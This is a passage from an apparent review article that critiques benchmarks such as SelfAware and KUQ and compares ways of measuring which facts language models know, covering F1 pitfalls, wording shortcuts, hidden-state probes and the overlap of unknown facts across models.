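The last example does have an answer, which is eight weeks at 3 dollars or just under five weeks at 5 dollars. One of the worked examples in the researchers' few-shot prompt has a similar problem. It asks how many 20-seat buses a class needs for 39 students and "several teachers", and gives the answer as unknown because two buses would be enough if there were only one teacher. But "several" means more than one, and three buses are the right answer for any number of teachers from 2 to 21.

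Models can express uncertainty in many ways, so Yin and colleagues wrote 16 reference sentences, such as "It is impossible to know" and "I'm not sure". A program compares the meaning of each part of a reply with these sentences, and the reply counts as uncertain if any similarity score exceeds 0.75. In a check on 100 replies, this rule identified 85% of the uncertain ones and mislabeled none of the others.

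The final score is the F1, which combines two rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The precision $P$ is the share of uncertain replies that were to unanswerable questions. The recall $R$ is the share of unanswerable questions that got an uncertain reply. Without worked examples, GPT-4 had the best score, 75.47% on 100 randomly chosen questions, using a prompt that allowed it to call an answer unknown. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally did better. Two volunteers averaged 84.93%, also on 100 questions, and the paper concludes that models lag well behind people.

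The human score appears to be a mistake, though, because it measures how well the volunteers found answerable questions, while the models' scores are for unanswerable ones. The volunteers judged the same questions and had recalls of 78.26% and 76.81%. With at most 100 questions, both figures are possible only if recall was calculated over 69 questions, and a random sample of 100 would contain about 69 answerable questions and 31 unanswerable ones. Recalculating the volunteers' scores for unanswerable questions gives 72% and 76%, an average of 74%. If that's right, GPT-4 had already matched them in 2023.

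### KUQ

For KUQ, Amayuelas and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions without a definite answer and to explain why the answer is unknown. Three other judgments then settled each question's category by majority vote. This produced 3,437 unknown questions in six categories:

| Category | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 676 | 19.7% | How do you describe happiness? |
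| Future unknown | 659 | 19.2% | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
| Ambiguous | 577 | 16.8% | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |
| Counterfactual | 568 | 16.5% | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? |
| False assumption | 520 | 15.1% | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
| Unsolved problem | 437 | 12.7% | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |

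The 3,447 known questions come from the same three datasets as SelfAware's, and the researchers matched them to the unknown questions with the same similarity program. They also reused SelfAware's 16 reference sentences.

GPT-4 got an F1 of 0.762, against 0.747 for GPT-3.5 and 0.742 for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. These scores are less impressive than they look. Half the questions in KUQ are unknown, so a program that declined every question would get about 0.67. (On SelfAware, where unanswerable questions are in the minority, it would get 0.47.)

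Fine-tuning on KUQ raised the F1 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, above GPT-4's score. However, its accuracy on known questions fell from 33% to 22%. The 7-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy fell from 30% to 21%, and its F1 didn't change. Both models gave about a third fewer correct answers, though the paper calls the loss of accuracy slight.

### Five reasons for having no answer

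The categories in these datasets mix at least five different reasons why a question has no definite answer:

- **Nobody knows yet.** Physicists may one day find a theory of everything, and in ten years anyone will be able to look up the top stock.
- **Nobody could know.** If nobody counted the crowd at Oasis's first gig, the number is probably lost for good.
- **People disagree.** Everyone can describe happiness, but the descriptions differ.
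- **The premise is false.** Detroit wasn't chosen to host the Olympics.
- **The question is underspecified.** A scale would settle the watermelon question once somebody said which watermelon.

Strictly, a universal unknown is a question that nobody has the answer to at a given date. Only questions that are unanswerable for the first two reasons fit that definition. The false premise and the missing watermelon are faults in the question, and no discovery would resolve a matter of taste.

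In KUQ, the strict universal unknowns are mainly the future and unsolved questions, which number 1,096, or 32% of the unknown half. In SelfAware, they are roughly the "no scientific consensus" and "imagination" categories, which make up about 40% of the hand-sorted sample. Counterfactuals are harder to classify because nobody can observe a world in which the US lost its war of independence, but a historian can still give a useful answer. Counting them all as universal unknowns would raise KUQ's share to 48%.

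The best reply also depends on why the question can't be answered. "I don't know" is a fine reply to a question about the top stock in ten years. It's a poor reply to "Why is grass purple?", an example from KUQ's instructions to its workers, because a good reply would point out that grass isn't purple.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets into one benchmark, therefore splits KUQ by category. It drops the counterfactuals, since speculating may be a good response to them, and leaves out SelfAware because its questions have no category labels. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, handled questions with unknown answers fairly well but struggled with the other kinds, such as false premises and underspecified questions, and one overall score for KUQ would hide that difference.

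### Newer results

Models have become much better at spotting strict universal unknowns. In 2022, they did little better than guessing on a BIG-bench set of 23 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. By 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues found near-perfect performance on the same set.

SelfAware gives a more confusing picture. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. They compared it with other models on SelfAware's unanswerable questions and on their own Abstain-Test, which includes math problems with missing information. The table shows how often each model declined:

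| Model | SelfAware | Abstain-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.7% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.8% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 91.4% | 68.1% |

Among the untrained Qwen models, the smallest declined to answer most often on SelfAware and least often on Abstain-Test, so its SelfAware score is poor evidence that it knows its limits best. The SelfAware figures also exclude the answerable questions, which means a program that declined every question would score 100%.

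DeepSeek-R1, which has extra training in reasoning, declined less often than DeepSeek-V3 on both tests. Similarly, in AbstentionBench, two models with such training declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than their counterparts without it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on KUQ and two datasets whose unanswerable questions come with a text that lacks the answer. They compared each model's score for the most likely first token of a refusal with its score for the most likely other token. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. These figures pool all three datasets, so the rate for KUQ alone could differ.

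### Passing on style alone

A model can learn to tell the unknown questions in KUQ from the known ones without using its own knowledge of their subjects. The unknown questions often ask about the future, opinions or imaginary situations, while the known ones come from trivia and reading tests and tend to ask for a specific name or date. Someone who had never heard of Oasis could guess that "What would music be like if Oasis had never formed?" is from the unknown half and "Which band made *Definitely Maybe*?" is from the known half.

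Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that SelfAware tests awareness of the question rather than self-awareness. The question "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has the label "unanswerable" for a small model, a large model and a person alike, however much each knows about mountains. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise points out that the categories in such benchmarks describe the question and stay the same for every model.

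Two studies from 2026 tested the shortcut directly. In one, *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and phrases in a question. Without access to any facts, it separated SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.94, and it did equally well on KUQ. A classifier trained on one dataset also worked on the other, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.91.

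So success on both datasets isn't much better evidence of self-knowledge than success on one. Amayuelas and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on KUQ also improved scores on SelfAware, for example from 0.469 to 0.739 for the 13-billion-parameter chat model. They took this as a sign of a general ability, but the models may only have learned the style that the two datasets share.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, ran a similar test on a smaller sample of SelfAware. A word-based classifier got an AUC of 0.87, while probes on the hidden states of five models got 0.97 to 0.99. Because wording alone predicts the labels this well, a probe's score by itself is weak evidence about the model's internal information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes subtracting the score of the best text-only classifier and treating only the remainder as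 evidence. Subtracting the word-based classifier's AUC from those of Wagner's probes leaves 0.10 to 0.12.

Some of this remainder seems real. Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that they could predict from the question's words, and a probe still separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. Wagner also used CREPE, a set of questions, some with false premises, that all come from one Reddit forum, so their style is less of a clue. The word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on it, and the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73. The models therefore have some internal sign that a question is faulty, though a much weaker one than the SelfAware scores suggest.

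### Answerable is not the same as known

Even if the probes detect something other than style, it might not be self-knowledge. The five models Wagner tested answered only 28% to 42% of the sampled "answerable" questions correctly, so each model lacked the answer to most of them. If the probes detected whether a model has the answer, they should have placed the questions it got wrong nearer to the unanswerable ones.

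For Gemma 2 2B, the probe gave answerable questions similar scores whether the model got them right (0.90 on average) or wrong (0.86), while unanswerable questions averaged −0.90. The training labels don't explain this grouping, since Wagner got much the same result after leaving the wrongly answered questions out of the training data. By contrast, the model's confidence in its answers was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but about the same for wrong answers as for answers to unanswerable questions.

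SelfAware's penalty for admitting such gaps, mentioned with the quadrants, can be large. Suppose a model knew the answers to as many of the answerable questions as GPT-4 got right and declined everything else. Its F1 would be 61%, well below GPT-4's 75%, because the roughly 1,340 answerable questions it declined would count as mistakes. (String matching probably missed some of GPT-4's correct answers, so the true penalty may be smaller.)

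A good score on SelfAware or KUQ shows that a model can recognize questions that call for a caveat, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model would admit to not knowing a fact such as Oasis's earlier name.

Pairs of nearly identical questions would make it harder to identify unanswerable questions by their style. One of Kamiński and colleagues' math datasets pairs each answerable problem with a slightly edited version that can't be solved. Their word-based classifier got an AUC of 0.24 on it, worse than guessing, probably because it gave the edited version of a problem the same label as the original it had seen in training. Such pairs would be harder to write for universal unknowns, but still possible. For example, "How many people were in Oasis at their first gig?" has an answer, while "How many people were at Oasis's first gig?" may not.

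### Labels with an expiry date

In 2023, "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" would have fit KUQ's "unsolved problem" category. In November 2026, a proof made with AI showed that the hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, is true. A dataset that still labeled the question unknown would now mark "yes" as a mistake. A model trained before the proof may still lack the answer, but that is now a gap in the model rather than in human knowledge.

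The examples in the two papers have held up better so far. Alien life and a theory of everything are still open questions as of December 2026. SelfAware's question about transportation won't be answerable until 2050. KUQ's instructions to its workers include a question about the top performing stock in 2030, which will have an answer by early 2031. The version in the paper's table asks about the stock "in 10 years", so it stays unanswerable because the date is always ten years after someone asks.

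Gold answers also go out of date. The instructions give "How old is Tom Cruise?" as an example of a known question, and the right answer changes every year.

Subjective and underspecified questions mostly keep their labels, so the questions that need rechecking are largely the strict universal unknowns, which in KUQ are the 1,096 future and unsolved questions. Neither paper dates its labels, which makes it harder to tell whether a confident answer is invented or based on information newer than the dataset.

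Kirichenko and colleagues dealt with a related problem in FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. They compared its versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024 and labeled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed between those dates, after the training cutoff of every model in the study. The same method could keep KUQ current if someone rechecked the open questions and saved each version with its date. But using a single cutoff for all models is only approximate, because a model whose training data ended in 2023 would also have missed answers that changed between then and October 2024, and those questions would still count as answerable.

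## Facts unknown to one model and facts unknown to all

SelfAware and KUQ give each question one label for all models. That can't work for the Boardwalk question, because some models can answer it and others can't. Researchers therefore build a separate set of known and unknown questions for each model, by asking it questions with recorded answers and checking which it gets right. Repeating this process for every new model takes a lot of work, so it would help if one model's labels also applied to another.

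### Borrowed and outdated labels

Cheng and colleagues, who counted the questions in each quadrant, also tried borrowing labels. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to decline unknown questions, using either its own labels or those of two other models of the same size:

| Source of the labels | Answered correctly | Declined, unknown | Declined, known | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 itself | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 74.75% |
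| Mistral | 18.35% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 69.00% |
| Baichuan | 8.85% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 61.92% |

With Baichuan's labels, Llama scored only 7 points above a program that declines every question. But the borrowed sets contained many "I don't know" labels, which made Llama decline more in general. Some of the loss may therefore come from the number of these labels rather than from differences in which facts the models know.

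Labels can also stop fitting when developers train the same model further. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models' answers to the same questions before and after further training. An average score can hide changes, since a model that forgets one US president and learns another still has the same score. They therefore counted the questions that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and subtracted the changes expected from guessing. For questions with $k$ options, if accuracy goes from $a$ to $b$, the share expected to go from right to wrong by luck is

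$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, that is about 2% of the questions. Training models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, but more for questions about culture and general knowledge. The researchers note that a lost answer may still be in the weights.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 201 models, including closed ones, partly on 400 questions about rare facts. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were both right on 66% of the questions that at least one of them got right. This overlap was 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, not much higher than the 56% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which come from different companies. It was 84% for GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro, which seem to share weights. The paper counts refusals as failures, so a version that declines more often appears to know less. Even so, a new version is a good reason to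 retest the known and unknown labels.

### Five models and 791,060 facts

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Owais Aijaz and colleagues tested how far labels for what one model doesn't know also apply to other models. They had the language model GLM-5.2 write questions about 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. It wrote each question separately in Arabic and English instead of translating it. They then put the questions to five other models, all open, with 8 to 120 billion parameters.

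Each model answered each question eight times at temperature 0.7. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, in Arabic, and gpt-oss-120B the lowest, in English. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, every model had at least 58% unknown. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the grader misjudged 5% to 13% of answers, depending on the model, mostly by rejecting correct ones.

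### Jaccard overlap and chance

To compare two models' sets of facts, Aijaz and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Li's percentages for pairs of models are also Jaccard overlaps. For models from different families, the unknown sets overlapped by 0.75 to 0.91 and the known sets by only 0.16 to 0.61. Models seem to differ more in which facts they know than in which facts they lack.

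However, large sets overlap a lot by chance. If two independent sets cover shares $a$ and $b$ of all the facts, their expected overlap is

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

Two independent sets that each cover 90% of the facts would have an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.81/0.99 = 0.82, and two that each cover 10% would have an overlap of 0.01/0.19 = 0.05. Independent models could therefore produce much of the contrast.

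Here are two invented pairs of models, tested on 1,000 facts. Each model knows 100 of them, and there is no weak category:

| | Both know | Only one knows | Neither knows | Overlap of known sets | Overlap of unknown sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 10 | 180 | 810 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Related models | 57 | 86 | 857 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

In the second pair, a model has a 57% chance of knowing a fact that the other knows, compared with 10% in the first pair. The second pair's overlap is 0.40 if we count known facts and 0.91 if we count unknown facts. Its correlation coefficient is 0.52 either way.

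Relative to chance, the real known sets overlapped more than the unknown ones. In Arabic, the known sets' overlap was 5 to 12 times the chance value, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for the unknown sets. But this comparison is also lopsided, because an overlap can't exceed 1. If chance already gives 0.82, the ratio can't exceed about 1.2.

A difference in size between two known sets also limits their overlap. In Arabic, the known set of Gemma 4 12B contained 6.5% of the facts and that of the 31B version 12.9%, so their overlap could be at most 0.50. The actual overlap was 0.40. This means that the larger set contained about 85% of the facts in the smaller one, so few facts were in the smaller set alone.

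Still, some of the differences between families are real. When the researchers tested one model twice, its known sets overlapped by 0.87 and its unknown sets by 0.98, so random variation between samples can't explain known-set overlaps as low as 0.16. Differences in size may explain part of those low overlaps.

### Predicting one model's gaps from another's

Reusing model A's labels for model B depends on how often facts unknown to A are also unknown to B. Across model families, 76% to 99% of the facts unknown to A were also unknown to B. Labeling every fact unknown would also do well on this measure, but A's labels did better by 4 to 22 points.

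One model's unknown facts predict another's better when the first model has fewer of them than the second, because the facts unknown to both then make up a larger share of the first model's list. Within the Gemma family, 98% of the facts unknown to the 31B model were also unknown to the 12B model. The 31B model knew almost twice as many facts as the 12B model in Arabic, and 17.0% compared with 10.0% in English, but at least 80% remained unknown to it in each language.

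Aijaz and colleagues suggest using one model's labels as a starting point for training another to decline to answer, but they didn't test this. Cheng and colleagues tried it on trivia questions, 45% of which Llama-2 knew, and got poorer results. Labels from another model are safest when nearly all the questions are unknown, but they also add the least information in that case.

### Cheaper labels and their stability

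The whole study took about 9,950 H100 chip-hours. Asking each question once, and repeating it only if the first answer is correct, would save time. When a single answer was wrong, the label based on all eight answers was "unknown" in 91% to 97% of cases, which is 8 to 20 percentage points better than labeling every question unknown. For Gemma 4 12B, this approach would cut computing time from about 310 chip-hours to 56.

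A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't identify a weak fact. For facts labeled known or weak based on all eight answers, one answer gave the same label only 57% to 79% of the time, and four answers gave the same label 88% to 94% of the time. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the smaller samples came from the same eight answers. When the researchers drew eight new answers per question from Gemma 4 12B, 98.9% of unknown labels stayed the same, as did 93.3% of known labels and 59.6% of weak ones. Only one of the 1,814 facts first labeled unknown changed to known.

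A probe on the hidden states needs no answers once it is trained. When applied at the end of the question, it separated known facts from those the model had failed on all eight attempts, with an AUC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and subject popularity at most 0.60. The test left out weak facts, so it was easier than labeling the whole collection would be. The researchers didn't compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the question's words, or with a probe on another model, so the probe may partly detect questions that are hard for any model.

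### Reasoning and hedging

Letting Gemma 4 12B reason before answering raised its share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average reasoning from 73 tokens to 1,420. Its share of known facts rose from 11.5% to 16.1% in Arabic and from 21.2% to 22.9% in English. These gains may be too high, because nearly half of the high-effort attempts ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and the results exclude questions with too few valid answers.

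At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This follows mostly from the definition, since a fact with eight valid answers counts as unknown only if at least seven of them are wrong. More informatively, Gemma and gpt-oss reasoned about twice as long on unknown facts as on known ones. These results do not establish whether the unknown facts are missing from the weights or merely hard to recall.

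The models also differed in how often they hedged, for example by replying "I don't know". The table gives the share of unknown facts for which at least one of the eight answers did so:

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss had almost the same share of unknown facts in Arabic, about 75%, but Qwen3.6 hedged on more than four times as many of them.

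### Unknown to all the models, but not to people

None of the 791,060 facts is a universal unknown, because each question comes from a sentence in Wikipedia. In a check of 1,500 answers, the source sentence never contradicted the recorded answer, though for 12% it didn't contain quite enough to settle the question.

"Unknown to all" here means unknown to five particular models, and a sixth might know some of these facts. In Arabic, the share of facts unknown to all five is at most about 75%, because that is the lowest share unknown to any one of them. The overlaps between pairs of models don't determine the exact figure.

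Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often all the models fail together. All 67 models in that study failed the same 5.2% of problems on a math test, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from those correlations. All the models also failed the same 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions when they had to write their own answers, but almost none when the questions were multiple choice. With that many models, at least one will nearly always pick the right option, even if only by luck.

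In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong option. All 160 have a recorded answer, so they aren't universal unknowns. When every model chooses the same other option, that is a reason to check whether the recorded answer is right.

### Closed models and other facts

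Aijaz and colleagues tested only open models, on facts from one culture. Closed models appear to make related errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, many of them closed, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

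This measure differs from the overlap of unknown sets. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one without having learned the same falsehood.

When models have to write their own answers about rare facts, the agreement mostly disappears, and two models that lack the same fact can make up different answers. Li found that the median rate of identical wrong answers was zero for pairs of models from different companies that had both failed at least ten of the same questions. Exceptions included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which gave the same wrong answer to 8 of 21 questions.

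Known sets can overlap much more on less obscure facts. Simhi and colleagues found overlaps of about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions for three open models. Chance alone would produce these overlaps only if each model knew about 89% of the TriviaQA questions and 75% of the Natural Questions ones, which is implausible for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But mistakes on facts that both models in a pair knew overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36, so labels for such mistakes are much harder to reuse across models than labels for what the models know.

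## Why the definitions disagree

Researchers can label the same fact known for one model and unknown for another because the models learned different things. The label can also change for a single model, with no change to its weights, when researchers switch criteria.

### One model under ten criteria

The table applies ten criteria to one model on the Boardwalk question. All the numbers are invented. As in the background example, greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces "The Stone Roses", although "Oasis" is the most probable complete answer.

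| Criterion | Rule for "known" | Invented result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | It is right | "The Stone Roses" | Unknown |
| Ten samples, lenient | At least one is right | 4 "Oasis", 2 "The Stone Roses", 4 other bands | Known |
| Ten samples, most common | No wrong answer is more common than the right one | The same ten answers | Known |
| Ten samples, majority | More than half are right | The same ten answers | Unknown |
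| Some phrasing | "Oasis" has a probability above 0.5 for at least one | 0.40, 0.45 and 0.85 | Known |
| All phrasings | "Oasis" has a probability above 0.5 for every one | 0.40, 0.45 and 0.85 | Unknown |
| Primed completion | More than half of eight attempts to complete the Wikipedia text are right | 7 of 8 | Known |
| Multiple choice | Right in at least three of four orders | 4 of 4 | Known |
| Probe ranking | Every right answer ranks above every wrong one | 6 of 6 pairs in order | Known |
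| Self-report | States at least 80% confidence | 40% | Unknown |

The three sampling rules give two different labels to the same ten answers. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) uses the "most common answer" rule with ten samples, while Calderon and colleagues require more than half. The self-report is accurate, since the model does answer "Oasis" 40% of the time, but it still fails its test.

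A model that meets a hard criterion doesn't necessarily meet the easier ones either. Some of Lin and colleagues' models could name a person unaided but couldn't reliably pick the same name from a list of four.

### What moves a label

At least eight differences between criteria can change a label:

| Difference | Effect on the label | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Some phrasings or all | Accepting any phrasing favors "known", requiring all favors "unknown" | Score the same answers under both rules |
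| Help in the prompt | Usually favors "known" | Give similar help with facts the model can't have learned |
| Number of samples | Depends on the rule | Draw more samples and compare the labels |
| Cut-off | A higher one favors "unknown" | Recalculate the labels over a range of cut-offs |
| Guessing | Favors "known" | Ask about events after the model's training |
| Grading | Strict grading favors "unknown", lenient grading "known" | Have people check answers of both kinds |
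| Reasoning | Usually favors "known" | Run the test with and without it |
| Training of a probe | Favors "known" if the probe learns clues of its own, "unknown" if it is too simple or its training data is too different | Compare it with a text-only classifier and with a probe on another model |

The effect of taking more samples depends on the rule. With one sample, a model that answers "Oasis" 40% of the time has a 40% chance of passing under either "at least one right" or "all right". With ten samples, its chance is 99.4% under "at least one right" and about 0.01% under "all right". Under a rule based on a share of the answers, such as "more than half", the model settles on one label as the samples increase, unless its true rate is exactly at the cut-off.

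Calderon and colleagues found that prompting three of the Gemma 3 models to reason made them more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to be consistently correct. Reasoning would therefore appear to increase knowledge under a lenient cut-off and reduce it under a strict one.

Graders can disagree about sensible answers. When asked how many iPhone 11s had been sold by March 2022, one model answered "approximately 160 million". The gold answer was 159.2 million. The Gemini grader accepted the model's answer, but the GPT-5 grader rejected it.

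For multiple choice, researchers can subtract an estimate of lucky guesses. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) does this when it compares GPT-4o's recall and recognition of the authors of the same 9,108 academic papers. With four options, the usual correction turns a score $s$ into

$$s' = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

so 70% becomes 60%. This assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options. If it can rule out two of them, it will still score 50%, which the formula turns into 33%.

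A probe needs to be compared with the model's own choices as well as with other classifiers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model picks. It measures how often the first probe and the model pick the same option. Low agreement shows a gap, but the first probe still needs the controls in the table.

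### Measurement error and real differences

Some disagreements are measurement errors. If a model answers a question correctly in three of eight samples on one run and five of eight on the next, the question's label may change under a majority rule even though the model's knowledge hasn't. More samples reduce this kind of error, but they don't correct bias, such as a grader that wrongly rejects "Liam Gallagher's band" every time.

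Other disagreements are real, because the criteria measure different things:

- Storage is whether the weights contain the fact. Primed completion is mainly a test of this.
- Access is whether a particular prompt brings the fact out. Greedy answers, repeated samples and changes of phrasing test this.
- Use is whether the model can apply the fact to another task, such as choosing among four bands or correcting an article about the gig.
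- Report is whether the model can tell someone that it has the answer.

A probe comes closest to a test of storage, but it only shows that hidden states contain information about the answer.

A model can store a fact, fail to recall it when given only the question, and correctly report that it is unsure. These three results would still differ with unlimited data.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmarks, borrows two ideas from psychological testing. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they don't agree too closely with those of tests of something else. Two tests of storage should therefore agree with each other better than either agrees with a self-report. If they don't, at least one of the two tests is probably measuring something other than storage.

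It also helps to repeat a test and see how many of its labels change. If 30% change, a 30% disagreement with another test is weak evidence that the two measure different things.

### Several criteria on the same questions

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer. They used 1,000 test questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The methods were:

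- the probability of the model's answer
- the confidence that the model states
- a classifier trained on hidden states
- asking the model whether its answer is right
- asking whether it needs more information
- adding "none of the above" to the options

Two methods agreed on as few as 7% of questions, as stated confidence and "none of the above" did for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag. "None of the above" and asking about more information agreed most often, on 62% to 89% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

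Both extremes of agreement are somewhat misleading. Two unrelated methods would agree on only 7% of questions if one accepted nearly every answer and the other rejected nearly every answer. This is plausible because the cut-offs, which Zhao and colleagues chose automatically using a separate set of questions, ranged from 0.01, which accepts almost every answer, to 0.98, which rejects almost every answer. When the answer options in HellaSwag were reshuffled, the stated-confidence method's consistency with itself was 0.05 with extreme cut-offs and 0.48 with a cut-off of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

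The high agreement may also come from how often the methods accept answers. The reported overlaps imply that "none of the above" flagged only about 6% of MMLU questions as gaps for Mistral. Two unrelated methods that each accept 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them by chance. Asking Llama 3.1 8B whether its own answer was right flagged about half of the MMLU questions, and this method agreed with the others on about half, as a coin toss would.

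The methods also labeled questions differently when the prompt changed. For Mistral on MMLU, asking whether the answer was right had the same overall score for detecting gaps, 0.50, with the original prompts and with slightly altered ones. But its consistency score was only 0.46 after the options were reshuffled, so many questions had different labels. A single worked example had a larger effect on the question about more information. The example's reply was "No", which Mistral probably copied, and the method's consistency with its original labels was only 0.04, compared with 0.74 after adding spaces to the prompt.

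All six methods test for uncertainty, so a confident wrong answer can pass all of them. The study covers only multiple choice, so it can't show whether primed completion and open recall would agree any better.

Ye and colleagues compared accuracy with other criteria on the same facts. For web facts that OLMo 2 7B had seen in training, 70% of its answers were right, but only 34% of its judgments about those answers were right. On the filtered questions about later events, 33% of its answers and 66% of its judgments were right. Each pair adds up to roughly 100%, as it would if the model called almost all its answers wrong. In that case, the model would know almost nothing by self-report, and its judgments would be more accurate on the questions it answered less accurately.

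That could be a misplaced threshold like the one Villuri and colleagues found in the logic problems, but an overall score isn't enough to tell. The 32B model didn't have this pattern on the web facts. The consistency results differed too. On the later events, the 7B model chose its most common option 73% of the time on average, so a rule based on consistency alone would count many of its wrong answers as knowledge.

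### Nearly everything encoded, or mostly unknown?

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of facts, while *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports that 67% to 93% of facts are unknown to the models it tested. Both studies took facts from Wikipedia, but they chose different ones and used different models, contexts and criteria.

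A few intermediate results show how much these differences matter:

| Model | Facts | Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | WikiProfile | Either of two tasks with the article's text, over half right | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | WikiProfile | The same | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | WikiProfile | All four questions without the text, over half right on each | 23.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Arabic Wikipedia, asked in English | One question without the text, at least 75% right | 10.0% |

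Changing the model lowers the figure by 34 points, and changing the test lowers it by another 40. The last step combines several changes, including a newer model and a different rule. It probably understates the effect of the facts, since answering one question is usually easier than answering four, two of which are reversed.

Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably stored, so that they could measure storage even in small models. The other study used mostly obscure facts about Arab culture as a deliberately hard case. Neither percentage is an estimate for facts in general, so both can be right.

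### Are the unknown facts missing?

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* argues that its unknown facts are missing from the models, rather than stored but hard to extract. Its first evidence is that, for at least 91% of these facts, the models never produced the gold answer in eight samples.

Eight failures are weak evidence about any one fact, but the results for all the facts together are stronger evidence. After eight failures, the true rate of correct answers for a fact could plausibly be as high as 31%. At that rate, exactly one correct answer in eight would be 3.6 times as common as none. Among the unknown facts, no correct answers in eight was at least ten times as common as one or more. If these facts all had the same rate, it would be around 1% or lower. The models therefore almost never give the correct answers to these questions, and drawing more samples would probably not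 change that much.

But the rate would also be near zero for a stored fact that this wording doesn't elicit, so Xia and colleagues gave the model a hint when it kept failing.

The second piece of evidence is the probe that separates known from unknown facts before the model answers. The researchers trained it on labels from the same eight-sample test, so it learned to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The test would also label a stored fact "unknown" if the model couldn't recall it, so the probe would learn to group that fact with missing ones. The probe's success therefore can't show whether an "unknown" fact is missing or stored but not recalled.

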